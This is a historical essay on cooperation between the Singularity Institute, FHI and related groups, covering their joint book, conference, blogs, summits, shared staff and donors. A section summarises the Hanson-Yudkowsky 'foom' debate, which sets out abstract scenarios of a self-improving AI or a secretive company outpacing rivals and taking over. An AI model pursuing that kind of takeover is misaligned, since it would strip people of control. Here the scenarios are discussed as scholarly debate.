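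In 2011 each organization was taking up the other's kind of work, which is some evidence that they had not agreed on a division. In February, Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the Singularity Institute's ideas wherever they might fit in the academic literature, to improve its prestige. The *Strategic Plan* made published research a top priority for the coming year. In September, the month of Sotala's post, FHI made Armstrong a research fellow to work on technical AI safety.

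## How the organizations cooperated

The Singularity Institute and FHI worked together on a book, a conference and two blogs, and sent speakers to each other's events, though they seem never to have agreed on who would study what. The Foresight Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation had smaller parts in some of this. If the same few people did most of the work, the number of organizations may be a poor measure of how much work was done.

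### A book and a conference

The first joint project was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on AI and one on the biases that distort judgment of very large risks. Timelines Wiki dates his contributions to 2005, although Oxford University Press did not publish the book until 2008. Bostrom was therefore working with the Singularity Institute's main researcher from about the time he opened his own institute.

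FHI launched the book at the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* in Oxford, held from 17 to 20 July 2008. The program on the conference website lists 21 lectures, on subjects from supernovas to insurance. Yudkowsky gave two, more than anyone else: "Rationally Considering the End of the World" and "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card". Judging by the titles, the second was the only lecture about AI. Sandberg spoke with two colleagues about errors in estimates of small risks, and Hanson spoke about social collapse.

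When FHI wanted a lecture on the dangers of AI, it invited a speaker from the Singularity Institute, as Foresight did 18 months later. FHI's Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for a decade and could have given the talk, but he was the host and gave only the opening remarks.

A third organization, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also took some credit for the conference. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) describes the organizers as "IEET's Nick Bostrom and new IEET Fellow Milan Cirkovic", working through FHI. This was accurate, since Bostrom had co-founded IEET, but anyone who adds up each organization's achievements separately will count the same conference twice.

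### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias, a blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking, started in November 2006. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes it as part of FHI and names Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the people who launched it. Hanson was the chief editor, and by his own account he became a research associate at FHI at about the same time.

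Histories disagree about whose blog Overcoming Bias was. In one place, Timelines Wiki credits Yudkowsky with founding it, and in another it describes the blog as Hanson's personal one. Sandberg presents it as part of FHI's outreach. An early contributor list preserved in the *Timeline of the rationality community* has 21 names, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel from FHI, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. According to *misc meta*, a notice posted there before Yudkowsky left, only eight people had contributed ten or more times. Bostrom was one of them, and so was Armstrong, who had not yet joined FHI's staff.

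Overcoming Bias listed several organizations as supporters but noted that none of them had paid anyone to blog. That may be true in a narrow sense, but the Singularity Institute employed Yudkowsky while he wrote there, so it contributed a large part of his working time. FHI mainly contributed its name and Hanson, whose salary came from George Mason University.

By November 2008 the blog had more than 250,000 page views a month, and both main writers wanted to post less often. In *whither ob*, Yudkowsky asked readers whether the blog should recruit about seven good authors to write one post a week each, let readers submit and vote on posts, or close and leave its archive online. He favored keeping it open with fewer posts and starting a separate community site. FHI and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for software if necessary.

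That site was LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with his old posts as its first material. Its software was based on Reddit's free code, and the company Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site. Yudkowsky wrote that he had revised the plans in discussion with "Robin" and "Nick", presumably Hanson and Bostrom.

Both institutes claimed credit for LessWrong. The site's original About page described it as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute" and did not mention the Singularity Institute. By December 2011 the site described itself as associated with both, in a passage quoted in *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011). When Sotala compared the two institutes, he counted LessWrong as the Singularity Institute's achievement because he wasn't sure what FHI had done. A commenter on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* replied that FHI's contribution was "primarily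 endorsement, a link", and Hanson's writing on the earlier blog.

Sotala's decision seems fair. Yudkowsky had supplied the posts and the plan, and nobody in that discussion named any work that FHI's paid staff had done on the new site. But an Oxford institute's endorsement was useful to a site that might otherwise have looked like one man's following. LessWrong had more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010.

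Little of this was openly about AI risk at first, although that subject concerned both institutes most. According to LessWrong's *topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky banned discussion of AGI and the Singularity on the site until the end of April 2009. He presumably wanted people to come for rationality and not for his own cause. Members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named", meaning the Singularity Institute. LessWrong was the two institutes' largest joint project, and it later brought many people to the subject of AI risk.

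### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit, an event the Singularity Institute later ran, took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program organized it, and the institute and the Stanford Transhumanist Association were co-sponsors. Tyler Emerson of the institute explained this in a correction to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, which had called the institute the main force behind the event.

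Founders of both FHI and Foresight spoke at the Singularity Summit. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Bostrom's talk was called "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks". Drexler spoke about nanotechnology, and Christine Peterson, Foresight's other founder, spoke about getting humanity and the biosphere safely through the Singularity. Bostrom's talk contrasts with the Oxford conference, because he was an outsider speaking about AI risk at an event that the Singularity Institute had helped arrange.

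Three days before the Summit, Hibbard complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes of the IEET. Hughes was on the speaker list the following year, though it isn't clear whether Hibbard's complaint contributed.

In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported for *Reason* magazine that about 600 people attended that second Summit in San Francisco. The announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, lists many of the people who had written or argued about the ethics and dangers of AI that decade: Goertzel, Hall, Hughes, Omohundro and Wallach. Peterson spoke again, and so did Neil Jacobstein, who had led the work on Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines.

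In 2008 Foresight became an official partner of the Summit. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* lists 15 partners, including an investment firm, a drug company and an engineering magazine, so partnership didn't necessarily mean close cooperation. Foresight Institute's *singularity summit 2008 to explore future of human technological progress* recommended the event to its readers, who would find many of the speakers familiar. Sandberg and Hanson were both on the program in New York in October 2009, according to Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog advertised the 2009 and 2010 Summits. One of its posts refers to donations supporting "our ongoing research", so somebody at the Singularity Institute must have written it and Lifeboat only published it.

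The Summits brought the groups together more often than any other event, but they were a weak form of cooperation on AI risk. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox wrote that they were "always off-topic" for the Singularity Institute, because speakers talked about whatever interested them. A supporter who replied to Fox had found it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute. But a conference where everyone agreed would have been less useful to a group that most AI researchers ignored.

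Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, also spoke at a Foresight event. On the first afternoon of Foresight's 2007 Vision Weekend, he led a session on biases among people who campaign about the future. In the same hour, according to Foresight Institute's *2007 Vision Weekend main page*, Peterson led a session on Foresight's own focus, called "Promote Benefits or Reduce Downsides?" Peterson had co-founded Foresight 21 years earlier, and she still treated its focus as a question to discuss with members.

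The AGI conferences, which Goertzel organized in 2008 and 2009, were more technical. In December 2012 the series was held in Oxford, just before FHI's own AGI conference. The two events were probably the closest the organizations came to bringing together people who wanted to build AGI and people who worried about it in one building for a week.

### Shared people and donors

Several people held posts in more than one of these groups:

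| Person | Posts |
|---|---|
| Michael Anissimov | Singularity Institute advocacy director from April 2004; Lifeboat fundraising director by late 2006; Singularity Institute media director from early 2009 |
| Michael Vassar | Lifeboat director of long-term strategy by late 2006; Singularity Institute president from 2009 to 2012 |
| Eric Drexler | Foresight co-founder and later chairman; at FHI from 2011 |
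| Nick Bostrom | FHI director; IEET co-founder |

Most of these posts did not overlap, as is usual when people change jobs in a small field. Anissimov's may have, because according to Timelines Wiki, it is unclear whether he left the Singularity Institute between his two jobs there. The table lists no one who worked for both the Singularity Institute and FHI, the two groups that did the most on AI risk.

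Earlier, while he was Foresight's chairman, Drexler praised *Creating Friendly AI*. This shows that the head of an older organization took the Singularity Institute's work seriously, but Foresight did not start a program on the subject. At FHI, Drexler worked on molecular manufacturing and published a book about it in 2013, before turning to superintelligence, of which he had a rather different view.

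Board memberships can mean even less. Fox's history lists Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the Singularity, as a member of the Singularity Institute's board until 2010. Somebody who had read the minutes replied that Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most. For most of that time, he apparently did not know he was a director, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson. A historian who relied on the list of directors would have inferred a closer tie between Kurzweil and the institute than there apparently was.

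Shared donors are harder to trace. Thiel and Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, but FHI's annual report for 2008–2009 lists its largest private donor, who gave £161,308, only as "Philanthropist #1". FHI's main funder was different, since Sandberg reports that about 60 percent of its money from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

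Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

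Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson didn't think a few more brilliant ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why we should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world when Engelbart's team came nowhere near doing so.

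Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's improvements did not feed back into the team strongly enough. He gave most weight to what he called "recursivity", how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more, and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A computer mouse is useful to an engineer but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to design.

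Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a race gets ahead, including how easily rivals can learn what the leader is doing. Suppose a company's tools improve by 10 percent every month. If nobody can copy them, they will be about 300 times as good after five years (1.1 to the power of 60). If rivals can copy each improvement within a month, the company will never be more than about 10 percent ahead. Hanson thought information had leaked more and more easily over history, which made him hopeful. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conditions and added several of his own, but he expected the feedback inside an AI to matter most.

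The early posts don't settle the question, and neither man had evidence about the kind of AI they were discussing. Engelbart's failure shows that good tools are not enough, but his team always depended on human brains, which the tools didn't change. Yudkowsky's comparison with the evolution of the brain has the opposite problem, since no rival species could read about the human brain and copy it.

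Hall had similar doubts about a sudden jump. These doubts mattered a great deal to the Singularity Institute because its plan to reach superintelligence first would be much less important if many AIs developed at roughly the same pace. But the dispute wasn't between the institutes. Hanson didn't speak for FHI, and Bostrom, who would soon write at length about self-improving machines, took Yudkowsky's concern more seriously.

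The two men also sometimes misunderstood each other, even after two years on the same blog. Hanson used "friendliness" to mean whether the winner of a race would dominate everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the word referred to an AI's final values and behavior, so a very powerful AI could still be Friendly. He added that if Hanson had thought otherwise, it showed "very little familiarity with my positions". Hanson apologized and changed the sentence. They debated the main question again in person in 2011 and still disagreed. The book's postscript includes "We Agree: Get Froze", a post by Hanson about cryonics, which they did agree on.

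### One network or several organizations

The organizations can reasonably be treated as one small network. Their events shared speakers, and Yudkowsky wrote for FHI's book and blog while he worked for the Singularity Institute. Sandberg largely concedes this about FHI. He writes that it was not the only early group working on many of its topics, and that associates in its wider network often contributed "the lion's share of field building". In his view, one of FHI's main roles was to give such people a stable place to meet.

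Counting the network as a whole, rather than each organization, gives a better idea of how many people independently concluded that AI was dangerous. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom's book is one piece of work, though it is part of the history of two institutes. Praise from Drexler and a partnership with Foresight do not add two more groups of researchers. A critic could also argue that people who read the same blog and went to the same conferences were likely to repeat one another's mistakes. The foom debate is some evidence against that, because one of the strongest attacks on the Singularity Institute's assumptions came from Robin Hanson, who had edited its main writer, Yudkowsky.

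Although they cooperated, the Singularity Institute and FHI each funded their own research and chose its topics. In November 2009 the Singularity Institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of its revenue that year. The theft did not affect FHI's budget. Bostrom could not assign work to Yudkowsky, and the Singularity Institute had no say in whom Oxford hired. If either institute had closed in 2009, the other would probably have survived. However, losing the Singularity Institute would have hurt Friendly AI research much more than losing FHI would have, because FHI had no one working on it full-time.

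The two organizations were also mild rivals, since they appealed to some of the same donors. Fox wrote in 2013 that FHI's work was rivaling MIRI's and in some ways surpassing it. He welcomed this as "Competition for the sake of humanity!", which would make little sense if the two were branches of one organization.

Although the organizations had many people in common, most of their cooperation concerned subjects other than AI risk. Yudkowsky's chapter was their most substantial joint work on AI risk before 2010. He wrote it at the Singularity Institute, and FHI's director included it in a book published by Oxford University Press, where scholars who had never heard of Friendly AI might read it.
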